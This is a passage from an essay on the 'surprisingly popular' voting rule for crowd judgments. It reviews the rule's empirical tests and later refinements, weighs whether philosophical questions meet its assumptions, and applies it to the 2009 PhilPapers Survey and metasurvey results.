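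The fix is to ask for the probability of each of the three kinds. The analyst can then work out what share each kind should produce, as in the coin example in the last section. Only the odd-looking benign kind matches 60%. But somebody has to know in advance which kinds to list.

### No informed minority

The Philadelphia example works because the people who answer "no" realise that most others will answer "yes". Suppose they assume instead that everybody learned about Harrisburg at school, and forecast that only 20% will answer "yes". The average forecast for "yes" is then 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 20% = 54.8%. The actual share is higher, at 60%, so the rule picks "yes", which is wrong. For the rule to pick "no", the people who answer "no" must forecast, on average, that more than 33% will answer "yes".

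The votes may also carry no information about which answer is correct, because people would vote the same way in either case. Ideal respondents would then forecast the vote shares exactly, so any gap between votes and forecasts is just error. If favourites win 65% of matches and fans know nothing else useful, a majority that always backs the favourite is right 65% of the time. A rule that overrules the majority at random in half the matches is right only 50% of the time.

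### Football, elections and basketball

Most questions in the 2017 experiments had answers that somebody could have known, but nobody knows the result of a game before it is played. For each week of the 2017–18 season of the National Football League (NFL), Lee and colleagues paid 100 online workers a dollar each to pick the winners, rate their confidence and estimate how many others would agree. They applied the rule only to people who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 a week. They chose this group after looking at the data, and the rule did much worse with everyone included.

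The paper originally reported that the rule got 174 of the 256 games right and narrowly beat the majority. Marcellin Martinie, who also works on these methods, then pointed out errors in the analysis. The *Corrigendum* lowers the figure to 170, against 172.5 for the majority of the same people, with a tie counted as half. The rule often disagreed with the majority but gained almost nothing by it. If ties count as misses for the majority, the rule was right in 41 games that the majority missed and wrong in 39 that the majority got right.

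*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three more tests, with designs registered in advance. Students predicted 216 football games, online workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections, and a group recruited mainly from basketball and betting forums predicted 465 basketball games. Everyone also took a quiz on the subject, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's opinions of their own expertise.

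| Correct predictions | Majority | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Football, top quiz scorers | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Elections, top quiz scorers | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, everyone | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

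The rule came first when applied to people who demonstrably knew the subject, including the basketball group, whose quiz scores were far above those of students and online workers. But its leads add up to only 12.5 correct predictions out of 791 for the top scorers in football and elections and the whole basketball group. Statistical models from the website FiveThirtyEight beat the rule in all three studies.

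The football study had selected people by how much they said they knew. The same method worked badly for the elections, where the rule, applied to self-described experts, got six more races wrong than the majority did.

### Rankings

The 2026 journal version of *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, by Hosseini and colleagues, treats each pair of items as a separate two-answer question, so respondents don't have to forecast every possible ranking. In the most demanding format, respondents rank the items and then predict the most common ranking. For each pair, the analyst checks whether more people ranked A above B than the forecasts implied.

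A predicted ranking contains no percentages, so the researchers had to supply them. In one of their illustrations, they assigned a forecast of 35% for A to anyone who ranked A above B but expected the most common ranking to put B above A. They assigned 40% to anyone who ranked B above A and expected the same of the most common ranking. If everyone expects B to come first, the method favors A, which needs only about 38% of the votes to win.

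The experiment had 720 online workers and 60 questions, each about the order of four countries by population, four films by box office takings or four paintings by auction price. Individual rankings were about as bad as random ones. With 20 respondents per question, the method still recovered the true order better than six standard voting rules that had three times as many votes. It was also better than those rules at identifying the top item for countries and films, but not for paintings.

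However, the researchers tuned the percentages using the correct answers to 15 of the questions. Someone with no answer key would have to use percentages tuned on another subject and hope they work for the new one.

Later work covers longer lists. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024), each person ranks only a few of the items. According to *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024), researchers don't yet fully understand when the approach recovers the true ranking or how many votes it needs.

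### Weighting people by what they know

The original rule can give uninformed people too much influence. Each person moves the comparison by the gap between their vote and their forecast. A Philadelphia respondent with the impression "yes" forecasts 78% "yes" and adds 22 points (100 − 78) to the "yes" side. A respondent with no impression who forecasts the prior of 75% and picks "yes" at random adds 25 points.

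*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) replaces votes with probabilities. Respondents give a probability for "yes" and forecast the group's average, and the rule compares the actual average with the average forecast. The clueless person says 50% and expects an average of 50%, so they have no influence. A "yes" person who says 60% and expects 51.2% adds 8.8 points for "yes", while a "no" person who says 20% and expects 46.4% adds 26.4 points against it. This version outperformed the original on 500 problems.

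The same numbers can also produce a better probability. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) weight each person's probability by the size of that gap. In the Philadelphia example, this lowers the group's estimate for "yes" from 44% to 33%.

A simple average counts shared information once for every person who has it. People's forecasts of that average rely even more heavily on what everyone knows, so Asa Palley and Jack Soll move the average away from the average forecast by the size of the gap between them. Here the average forecast is 49.3%, which is 5.3 points above the actual average of 44%, so the corrected estimate is 38.7%. Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, instead use such forecasts to weight the judges.

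### Siding with the better forecasters

A simpler remedy comes from Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*:

1. Each respondent gives a probability that the statement is true and forecasts the group's average probability.
2. The analyst divides the respondents into those who think the statement is probably true and those who think it is probably false, and averages the forecasts within each camp.
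3. The camp whose average forecast is closer to the group's actual average wins.

In the Philadelphia example, the actual average is 44%. The "yes" camp's forecast is off by 7.2 points and the "no" camp's by 2.4, so the answer is "no".

The method is closely related to the surprisingly popular rule, which is easiest to see with shares of the vote instead of probabilities. As long as the "yes" camp forecasts more "yes" votes than the "no" camp does, the actual "yes" share is closer to the "yes" camp's forecast exactly when it is above the midpoint between the two forecasts. So both rules compare an answer's actual share with the average forecast, but the surprisingly popular rule weights every person's forecast equally, whereas this one weights the two camps equally, whatever their size.

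In this table, the correct answer wins under either rule if its actual share is higher than that rule's figure:

| Example | Actual share for the correct answer | Average forecast (surprisingly popular) | Midpoint of the camps' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 40% | 26.8% | 28% |
| Easy question | 95% | 97% | 88% |
| Odd-looking benign lesion | 60% | 66.4% | 62.8% |
| "No" people who think everyone knows | 40% | 45.2% | 51% |

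Giving each camp equal weight fixes the failure on the easy question, because the large correct camp no longer sets the standard almost by itself. The other two failures remain. If everybody forecasts 50%, the camps tie and the method picks no answer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method gives the correct answer if people who are right about a question also tend to predict the group better. That assumption is very close to the conclusion, so the evidence matters more than the proof. They tested the method on answers about the 50 state capitals that Wilkening and colleagues had collected from 89 people. Their method got two wrong, and the majority got 24 wrong. The surprisingly popular rule got five or seven wrong, as the paper's text and supplementary table differ. On 500 school-level science statements, the two methods did about equally well, with 79 and 81 errors, against 114 for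 the majority.

People also find the reasoning persuasive. In an experiment, about 800 participants estimated the probability that each statement about a state capital was true, saw advice drawn from earlier answers, and estimated again. Participants told which camp had better predicted the group's answers improved more than those told the majority's view or which camp was more confident. Another group got the same advice as the first but was told it came from a coin flip, and improved less.

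### Where the rule helps

The science statements come in five levels of difficulty, with 100 at each level:

| Difficulty | Majority errors | Surprisingly popular errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 29 | 15 |
| 4 | 35 | 25 |
| 5 | 32 | 27 |

On the easiest statements, the vote makes almost no errors, and the rule does slightly worse. The rule helps most on statements of medium difficulty, where it roughly halves the errors. On the hardest statements, the gain is smaller. Zhang and colleagues found that the link between being right and predicting others' answers well was weaker on harder questions, perhaps because people who know an obscure fact have little idea how many others know it.

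The state capitals show the same pattern more sharply. In the 17 states where the largest city is the capital, the majority made no errors and the rule made one. In the other 33, the majority made 24 errors and the rule made six. Nearly everyone who thinks Philadelphia is Pennsylvania's capital thinks so because it is the state's largest city, and anyone who knows the capital is Harrisburg can see why they make that mistake.

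Football lacks both features. Nobody knows before a game who will win, and the favourite's reputation, unlike Philadelphia's, is usually good evidence. A fan who picks the underdog can correctly predict that most people will disagree without knowing anything the majority doesn't.

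## Whether philosophical questions meet the assumptions

A researcher could ask a few hundred philosophers whether moral realism is true, have each of them forecast the others' answers, and see which answer beat its forecast. The case for believing that answer goes like this:

1. One of the listed answers is correct.
2. Philosophers' answers depend on evidence that favours the correct one.
3. Philosophers share a rough view of how opinion would look if each answer were true.
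4. Once the truth is fixed, philosophers' judgments are independent of one another.
5. Philosophers who see further than their colleagues also foresee where those colleagues will go wrong.
6. So the surprisingly popular answer among philosophers is probably correct.

The theorem doesn't have to assume separately that respondents can foresee other people's mistakes, because its ideal respondents calculate their forecasts perfectly. Real philosophers don't, so the argument has to add that assumption for them.

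### A correct answer on the list

The rule picks an answer whether or not a correct one exists. McCoy and Prelec report that about half the students in the "Repent" sign experiment agreed to wear the sign. Those students predicted that 61% of the others would agree, and the students who refused predicted 30%. The average forecast was therefore about 45%, which makes "yes" the surprisingly popular answer. But each student was answering a question about themselves, so "yes" isn't the correct answer for the group.

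Some philosophical questions may have no correct answer. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) considers whether philosophers fail to agree because some of their subjects contain no objective truths, and he has some sympathy with that view of ethics. A lack of moral facts would be a serious problem for a poll on whether eating meat is wrong. It would matter less for a poll on whether moral realism is true, because the correct answer would then be "no".

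People may also mean different things by the same words. Suppose half of a profession uses "free will" to mean acting on one's own desires, and the other half uses it to mean being able to act differently given exactly the same past. Both halves could be right, but the rule would still count one of them as wrong. Chalmers thinks that many debates about free will are partly verbal in this way, though a real disagreement often remains once the terms are clear.

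A third difficulty is that survey answers are coarse. Chalmers describes how philosophers respond to objections by refining a theory instead of giving it up, so a label like "utilitarianism" ends up covering many positions. Opinion might look quite different depending on which version is right. The skin lesion example had this structure, and the rule overruled a correct majority there even though every doctor reasoned perfectly.

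### Answers that depend on evidence

The usual reason for trusting a majority of philosophers is that they are experts. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, tests this using Condorcet's theorem, which applies only if they are right more than half the time on average. Smith argues that we have no good reason to think they are, because of myside bias, the tendency to seek and judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing. Later research found that more intelligent people are no less prone to this bias. A philosopher who starts with a strong opinion is therefore likely to be right only if that opinion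 was right to begin with. Philosophers do sometimes change their minds (Frank Jackson gave up his own argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical), but Smith thinks that bias helps explain why this is rare.

The surprisingly popular rule can work despite a lot of this bias, because it only requires that an answer get more votes if it is true than if it is false. Suppose that, whatever the arguments, 60% of a profession will say "yes" and 30% will say "no", while the remaining 10% follow the arguments and are right 70% of the time. Then 67% say "yes" if that is the correct answer, and 63% say "yes" if it isn't. The majority says "yes" in both cases, but if the average forecast of the "yes" vote is 65%, the rule gets both cases right.

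But the margin is only two points. If the average forecast were three points too high or too low, the rule would get one of the two cases wrong. If fewer philosophers followed the arguments, the margin would be even smaller.

The history of philosophy isn't encouraging about how much philosophers respond to evidence. Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions far less than scientists have. By his count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 open problems that the mathematician David Hilbert listed in 1900, and partly solved another seven. Almost none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has come close to a generally accepted answer. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) makes a similar observation, and adds that philosophers now publish far more than they used to.

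Some theorists conclude that most philosophers are unreliable. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* describes their argument that, because nobody can tell who the reliable ones are, nobody's philosophical opinions are justified. It would be circular to answer this argument by using the surprisingly popular rule to find the reliable philosophers without an answer key, because the rule only works if some philosophers are responding to the truth in the first place.

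The evidence could still have an effect without producing consensus. Chalmers himself attributes the lack of consensus to philosophical arguments nearly always containing a premise that opponents can reject without much difficulty. Such an argument won't convert a committed opponent, but it may persuade someone undecided, and in theory a few such people are enough for the rule to work. Philosophers also widely agree on some negative results, such as Edmund Gettier's demonstration that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge.

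Smith's argument suggests that the rule is more likely to work on technical questions than on questions about God or the good life, because people come to those with convictions. Smith warns, though, that students can form strong convictions about technical questions too. The most pessimistic possibility, which Chalmers attributes to Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen but regards as unsettled, is that humans aren't clever enough to answer the big questions. If so, the votes on those questions are probably no evidence about the answers.

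### How opinion would look if the truth were different

The theorem compares the actual world with one in which a different answer is correct. Such a world is easy to imagine in the Philadelphia example, since Pennsylvania could have chosen that city as its capital. But philosophers usually hold that a claim like moral realism, if true, is necessarily true. There would then be no possible world in which it is false, so it seems to make no sense to ask how many philosophers would accept it in such a world.

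The reply is that the theorem only needs alternatives that are possible for all the respondents know. In *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, Chalmers (2011) distinguishes these from ways things might have been. For example, Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both Venus. They couldn't have been two different objects, because Venus couldn't have been distinct from itself. But someone who doesn't know that both are Venus can't rule out that they are different objects.

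This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the notion Chalmers mainly uses excludes anything that reasoning alone could rule out, however long it took. It excludes a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, even for people who lived before anyone had proved it. If reasoning alone could settle whether moral realism is true, the notion would also exclude one of the two answers to that question.

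*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) offers a less demanding notion of a possible world, building on a 1967 idea of Ian Hacking's. A world is "personally possible" for someone if nothing they have experienced or worked out so far rules it out. A standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who doesn't will accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible world. Pettigrew argues that only personally possible worlds should count. On this view, a logic student halfway through checking a formula can sensibly be 60% sure of it, even though it is a logical truth. A philosopher can be 60% sure of moral realism in the same way, and the calculations with Bayes' rule still work.

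For example, 91 is necessarily not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91. Someone who isn't sure whether it is prime might still reason that 95% of people would call it prime if it were, and 70% would if it weren't, because it has no obvious factors. They could base these figures on experience with similar-looking numbers, without imagining a world in which 7 × 13 is something else.

I think the real obstacle is that philosophers have no comparable experience to draw on, because so few of their big questions have agreed answers, rather than necessity. Smith points out that philosophers don't even agree on what counts as evidence, and their disagreement over intuitions about imaginary cases is notorious. Each side may therefore have its own idea of how people would answer if that side were wrong.

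This can reverse the result. Suppose moral realism is false, but 65% of philosophers accept it anyway because they grew up treating morality as objective. If it were true, 70% would accept it. If they all start from even odds and know both percentages, they will predict, on average, that about 67.5% accept realism. The actual share is lower, so the rule correctly rejects realism.

Now suppose the realists think only 30% would accept realism if it were false, because they believe the mistake would be easy to spot. They become 70% sure of realism and forecast 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. The anti-realists still forecast about 67%. The average forecast falls to about 61%, below the actual share of 65%, so the rule selects realism.

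### Shared influences

Philosophers read the same books and often studied under the same people. Smith still thinks philosophers are independent enough for Condorcet's theorem, because they rarely adopt a view just because a colleague holds it. Following opinion leaders to some extent has the same effect as making the group smaller, a result Smith credits to David Estlund.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) are more worried. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* calls the independence assumption "notoriously violated", because votes can have common causes that link them even once the truth is fixed. Some of these causes are evidence, while others are unrelated to the truth. Slides for the paper propose assuming instead that votes are independent once all the common causes are fixed. *Independent Opinions?*, also by Dietrich and Spiekermann, distinguishes four notions of independence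 and shows that which one applies depends on how people influence one another.

How these influences affect the surprisingly popular rule depends on whether philosophers allow for them in their forecasts. Chalmers gives the example of W. V. Quine, who attacked the distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. The distinction was unpopular for decades afterwards, and Chalmers thinks this was partly because of Quine's powerful position and his effect on graduate students.

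Suppose Quine's influence lowered support for the distinction by 20 points, whether or not the distinction is real. If everyone knew this, their forecasts would also be 20 points lower, and the comparison would be unaffected. If they thought his influence had lowered support by only 10 points, support would be 10 points lower relative to the forecast, and the rule might reject the distinction only because people had underestimated his influence.

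### Foreseeing other people's mistakes

Even ideal respondents show the false consensus effect, so expecting others to share one's view isn't a problem in itself. But the rule works only if the people with the better evidence realise that others lack it.

There is some reason to expect this of philosophers, who spend years learning the best arguments for views they reject. Someone who has found the flaw in a tempting argument may well remember being tempted by it. But G. A. Cohen, in the lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, discusses the suggestion that each community hears a deeper case for its own beliefs than for rival ones. If so, philosophers may know only a shallow version of the opposing case and underestimate how many of their colleagues find it convincing.

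Good forecasts can also come from knowing people rather than arguments. A professor who has sat on twenty hiring committees probably knows very well who believes what, but may be no better at metaphysics as a result. In the experiments with school science statements, the link between being right and forecasting well was weaker on harder questions, and questions that have divided philosophers for centuries are presumably among the harder ones.

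Pluralistic ignorance is a more serious problem. This is psychologists' term for when many people privately hold a view but wrongly think that hardly anyone else does. The usual example is a university where most students are uneasy about heavy drinking, but each thinks the others are fine with it. A view held this way will be surprisingly popular whether or not it is true.

### Four invented professions

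Each of these imaginary professions has a majority view and a minority view. The figures are invented, and everybody answers honestly.

| Profession | Actual minority share | Average forecast of that share |
|---|---|---|
| A few people know a decisive new argument | 28% | 13.6% |
| Two schools train their own students | 42% | 40% |
| People hold a taboo view in private | 30% | 8% |
| A sect underestimates its own size | 30% | 24% |

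The rule chooses the minority view in all four.

In one hypothetical case, a fifth of the profession has read a new argument that refutes the orthodox view, and all of them reject that view. Of the other four fifths, 10% reject it for other reasons. People who haven't read the argument forecast that 10% of the profession will reject the orthodox view, and people who have read it correctly forecast 28%. Here the rule works as intended and identifies an insight that most of the profession has missed. The LSE abstract for *Are Philosophers Absurd?* suggests looking for philosophical progress in small research communities instead of the whole profession, and the rule might detect this sort of progress.

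But if the new argument contained a subtle mistake that its readers hadn't noticed, people would give the same answers and forecasts as if it were sound, and the rule would select the mistaken answer. The effect is also temporary. Once everyone knows that 28% of the profession rejects the orthodox view, they will all forecast 28%, and that answer will no longer be surprisingly popular, even if the argument is sound.

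In 1961 Cohen had to choose between graduate study at Harvard and at Oxford. Smith reports that Cohen later observed that most of his Oxford contemporaries accepted the distinction Quine had attacked, while most of those who trained at Harvard didn't. Suppose 60% of a profession trained at a school where 90% accept the distinction, and 40% at a school where 10% do. Then 42% of the profession rejects it. If members of the larger school predict that 30% reject it and members of the smaller school predict 55%, the average prediction across the profession is 40%. Rejection is more common than predicted, so the rule selects it as the answer.

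If members of the smaller school had forecast 65% instead, the average would have been 44%, and the rule would have accepted the distinction. Everyone's views and evidence would be the same, so the verdict depends only on how badly each school misjudges the other.

Cohen's lecture explains why this should bother the philosophers themselves. He imagines identical twins separated at birth, one raised Presbyterian and the other Catholic, who each realise that they would have had the other's religion if they had swapped homes. He argues that it seems irrational to keep such a belief unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than your twin's. A poll wouldn't settle the matter for the twins, because it would have the same problem as the poll of the two schools.

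**The taboo view.** In an anonymous survey, 30% admit to a view that nobody defends in public. Those who hold it predict that 15% will admit to it, and everyone else predicts 5%. The view might be an important truth that people are afraid to state, or a prejudice that they are ashamed of. It is 22 points more common than respondents predicted on average, the largest gap in the table, but the gap shows only that people have kept quiet about it.

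Suppose 30% of the profession belongs to a sect with a charismatic founder. Its members see themselves as an embattled few and forecast that 10% of the profession will endorse its doctrine, while outsiders correctly forecast 30%. The average forecast is 24%, so the doctrine beats it by six points, but only because the members underestimate their numbers. If they had forecast 50%, the average would have been 36% and the doctrine would have lost.

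The sect's members can't be identified by their underestimate of their own numbers, because people with real insight can make the same error. The people who correctly answered "no" in the Philadelphia example did. The rule from Zhang and colleagues selects the answer of the group that forecasts better, which rules out the sect's doctrine. It still selects the taboo view, because the forecasts of people who hold that view are off by 15 points and everyone else's are off by 25.

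A better test might be to circulate the minority's reasons and poll everybody again. A decisive argument should win over some of the people who hadn't read it, while the sect's numbers should stay about the same. Myside bias would weaken this test, and a clever fallacy could pass it, but people who could find the mistakes would at least see the arguments.

### What philosophers think in private

The truth serum's goal is easier to meet, because the method is only meant to get people to report their opinions honestly, whether or not the question has a correct answer. Someone who believes a doctrine only because of where they studied can still report truthfully that they believe it.

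This could be useful in the profession with the taboo. Suppose someone who holds the taboo view thinks that 15% of the profession agrees, that these people will also forecast 15%, and that everyone else will forecast 5%. This person expects an information score of about +0.93 for admitting to the view and −0.09 for giving the orthodox answer. If the survey is anonymous and the payment matters more than any remaining fear of exposure, they should tell the truth. The researcher would then learn that 30% of the profession holds a view that hardly anyone thought was common, which is worth knowing even if the view is wrong. (So far, though, experiments with philosophical survey questions have given little evidence that the truth serum makes answers more honest.)

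The incentive still depends on what respondents believe about one another. A member of the sect might think that only 10% of the profession belongs to it, but know that outsiders estimate 30%, and perhaps attribute their higher estimate to paranoia. This member has a reason to lie, because they expect an information score of −0.99 for an honest answer and +0.23 for denying the doctrine.

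## What philosophers predicted about one another in 2009

In November 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey, which asked professional philosophers for their views on 30 questions about subjects such as God, free will and morality. They also ran a metasurvey, in which philosophers predicted the Survey's results. Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, published the average predictions beside the actual answers. For a question with two possible answers, the surprisingly popular rule requires only these two sets of figures.

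Bourget and Chalmers collected the predictions because they suspected that a view becomes received wisdom when most philosophers believe that most philosophers believe it, whether or not most of them do. They didn't apply the rule, and they don't claim that a view's popularity is evidence that the view is true. The verdicts below come from applying the rule to their published averages.

### The two surveys

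The target group was 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries and mostly in the analytic tradition. Of these, 931 answered the Survey and 216 completed the metasurvey. Each Survey question offered two to four short labels, such as "moral realism" and "moral anti-realism". Respondents could accept a view, lean towards it, or give another response, such as saying they were undecided or the question was too unclear.

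Philosophers consistently underestimated how many of their colleagues would give one of these other responses. Bourget and Chalmers therefore removed those responses from both the answers and the predictions, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. On moral realism, for example, 56.4% were in favour, 27.7% were against and 15.9% gave another response. After rescaling, 67% were in favour and 33% were against. All the shares below are rescaled this way.

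The individual predictions were poor, with an average error of about 15 points. On many questions most of the errors went in the same direction, so they did not fully cancel out.

### Questions with two answers

Twenty-one of the 30 questions had two possible answers. On 16 of them, one answer clearly beat its average forecast:

| Surprisingly popular answer | Average forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
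| Aesthetic value is objective | 32.3% | 54.3% |
| There is an analytic-synthetic distinction | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| Science describes the world as it really is (scientific realism) | 67.0% | 86.6% |
| Moral judgments are beliefs that can be true or false (cognitivism) | 60.1% | 79.5% |
| Divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five | 70.5% | 89.9% |
| Laws of nature are more than regular patterns (non-Humeanism) | 52.1% | 69.8% |
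| Some knowledge doesn't depend on experience (a priori knowledge) | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% |
| Reason, more than experience, is the source of knowledge (rationalism) | 33.5% | 44.3% |
| What a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings (content externalism) | 62.7% | 71.9% |
| Abstract objects such as numbers exist (Platonism) | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| Atheism | 76.0% | 83.3% |
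| What justifies a belief can lie outside the believer's awareness (externalism about justification) | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| The mind is not wholly physical (non-physicalism) | 27.6% | 32.4% |
| Classical logic | 72.4% | 77.0% |
| No moment is objectively the present (the B-theory of time) | 58.5% | 63.0% |

Only two of these, rationalism and non-physicalism, are minority views. On the other 14 questions, the rule gives the same answer as a simple vote.

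The remaining five questions are too close to call, because the average forecast on each was within 1.2 points of the result. They concern naturalism, moral motivation, proper names, teletransportation and Newcomb's problem (whether to take one box or two). Individual forecasts typically missed by 12 to 16 points, so an average of 216 of them has a random error of about a point.

In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, a short early summary, Bourget and Chalmers contradict themselves about the trolley problem. They write in one place that philosophers underestimated support for not switching the trolley to the other track, and in another that they underestimated support for switching. The figures in the full paper show that philosophers underestimated support for switching. The summary also gives the forecast on laws of nature as 50:50, rounded from 52:48.

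### Questions with more than two answers

On each of the other nine questions, the answer that beat its forecast by the most points was also the most common one:

| Question | Surprisingly popular answer | Average forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge claims | What counts as "knowing" varies with context (contextualism) | 39.0% | 54.1% |
| Truth | A statement is true if it matches reality (correspondence theory) | 47.3% | 61.6% |
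| External world | It exists and we can know about it | 76.7% | 89.9% |
| Perception | Experience represents the world as being some way | 41.3% | 54.5% |
| Free will | It is compatible with determinism | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| Politics | Egalitarianism | 50.1% | 59.0% |
| Zombies (physical copies of people, without consciousness) | Conceivable but impossible | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| Personal identity | It depends on psychological continuity | 48.5% | 53.6% |
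| Ethics | Duties and rights come first (deontology) | 34.4% | 38.3% |

On the first eight questions, no other answer beat its forecast. The ethics result is less clear. Deontology beat its forecast by 3.9 points, and virtue ethics, which puts good character first, beat its forecast by 2.8. But virtue ethics had a lower forecast, so dividing the actual share by the forecast, instead of subtracting, gives both answers a ratio of about 1.1.

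The prediction-normalized vote is the right method for such questions, but it requires separate forecasts from the supporters of each answer, and Bourget and Chalmers published only the overall averages.

### The count

Bourget and Chalmers sorted the 30 questions by the kind of mistake philosophers made, and their groups translate directly into verdicts:

| What philosophers got wrong | Questions | Surprisingly popular answer |
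|---|---|---|
| Predicted the wrong leading view | 4 | The actual leading view |
| Predicted a close result, but one view had a large majority | 3 | The majority view |
| Predicted the right leading view, but underestimated its support | 16 | The leading view |
| Underestimated a minority view | 2 | The minority view |
| Almost nothing (within 1.2 points) | 5 | Too close to call |

The rule gives the same answer as the vote on 23 questions and a different one on two. Adding the forecasts to the Survey's results therefore changes very little.

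They would be more useful to somebody relying on the profession's reputation. In the first group, philosophers expected most of their colleagues to think that aesthetic value is subjective and that abstract objects don't exist. They also expected consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, to lead in ethics, and invariantism, the main rival of contextualism, to lead on knowledge claims. All four predictions were wrong, but an ordinary poll is enough to correct them.

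### Cautious forecasts

One would expect this much agreement with the majority if people simply forecast too close to 50%, and at least one person did so deliberately. In the PhilPapers forum thread *How did you do on the Metasurvey?*, a participant describes the profession as split about equally between two broad camps. This person therefore predicted about 45% to 40% on everything except a few clear cases, and came 575th out of 728.

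Suppose everybody shifted their honest forecast a quarter of the way towards 50% before reporting it. The quarter is invented, because nobody knows the real figure. The reported forecast of 76% for atheism would then imply an honest forecast of 84.7%. This is higher than the actual 83.3%, so the rule would choose theism. It would also choose non-classical logic, and the minority view on all five questions that were too close to call. Across the 21 questions with two answers, it would choose the majority view on 12 and the minority view on nine.

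This problem doesn't affect the four verdicts in favour of objective aesthetic value, Platonism, rationalism and non-physicalism, because the forecasts were further from 50% than the votes were. Correcting the forecasts for caution would only make these answers more surprising.

In all four cases, philosophers overestimated how many of their colleagues held the view that tends to go with naturalism, roughly the idea that philosophy should follow science's methods and its picture of the world. In the Survey, naturalists were more likely than other philosophers to be physicalists, empiricists and nominalists (who deny that abstract objects exist), and to think that aesthetic value is subjective. Philosophers seem to have thought their colleagues were more hard-headed than they were, although they predicted the share of self-described naturalists almost exactly.

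One possible explanation is that only some philosophers have appreciated the good arguments for the less hard-headed views. Another is that older philosophers based their predictions on the profession they had joined decades earlier. Younger philosophers made better predictions, and year of birth had the strongest correlation with accuracy that Bourget and Chalmers report (0.29).

Philosophers expected their peers to split evenly on the analytic-synthetic distinction, but 71% accepted it. They may have remembered how unpopular Quine had made the distinction and not noticed that its support had recovered. That alone could produce the gap, whether or not Quine was right.

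### Who made the forecasts

Ideally all the voters, or a random sample of them, also make forecasts. Bourget and Chalmers (2009), in *The Philosophical Metasurvey*, told people on the first page that they should already have answered the main Survey, so most forecasters had probably voted too. But the forecasters were volunteers, and there were fewer than a quarter as many of them as voters. They also had no financial reason to try hard. Bourget and Chalmers considered a prize for the most accurate forecaster, but decided against it because they didn't want people to guess when they had no idea.

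The forecasters may therefore have held different views from the voters, which could bias the average forecast. If supporters of a view forecast 10 points more for it than opponents do, and the share of supporters is 20 points higher among the forecasters than among the voters, the average forecast would be two points too high. A two-point error couldn't explain the 22-point gap on aesthetic value, but it is over 40% of the gap on non-physicalism.

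It is unclear whether supporters of a view forecast more support for it than its opponents do. Bourget and Chalmers found that, on average, philosophers underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated that of opposing views by 1.4. This doesn't rule out the false consensus effect, although it looks like the opposite. Suppose 70% of philosophers hold some view, and everybody forecasts 60% for it, whatever they think themselves. The 70% underestimate their own side by 10 points and the other 30% overestimate theirs by 10, so the average error is an underestimate of 4 points. This happens only because most philosophers in the example belong to the side that everyone underestimated.

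Settling this would require comparing the forecasts of supporters and opponents on each question. That comparison would also show which camp predicted the profession better, which an analyst needs to know to use the rule from Zhang and colleagues. The nearest published evidence is a list of the views associated with accurate forecasting across the whole metasurvey. People who accepted a priori knowledge, cognitivism, the analytic-synthetic distinction, moral realism or rationalism tended to forecast better, and all of these are surprisingly popular answers. This is mildly encouraging for the rule, but people who expect others to share their views will forecast better when most people underestimate how common those views are, whether or not the views are true.

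### Comparison with specialists

Without an answer key, one might check the rule against the philosophers who have thought hardest about each question. Bourget and Chalmers list the largest differences between specialists and everyone else. Ten of them bear clearly on a surprisingly popular answer:

| Surprisingly popular answer | Specialists' field | Support among non-specialists | Support among specialists |
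|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value is objective | Aesthetics | 54% | 74% |
| Platonism | Metaphysics | 47% | 62% |
| Rationalism | Epistemology (the study of knowledge) | 42% | 56% |
| Deontology | Normative ethics | 36% | 50% |
| Egalitarianism | Political philosophy | 56% | 77% |
| Correspondence theory of truth | Epistemology | 58% | 70% |
| Contextualism | Epistemology and philosophy of language | 59% | 45% |
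| Non-Humean laws | Philosophy of science | 72% | 54% |
| Externalism about justification | Epistemology | 65% | 49% |
| Atheism | Philosophy of religion | 87% | 21% |

Specialists lean towards the surprisingly popular answer on six of these questions and away from it on four, which is hardly better than a coin would do. (The published specialist figures for contextualism and invariantism add up to 106%, so at least one must be wrong. But epistemologists also liked contextualism less than other philosophers did in a later survey.)

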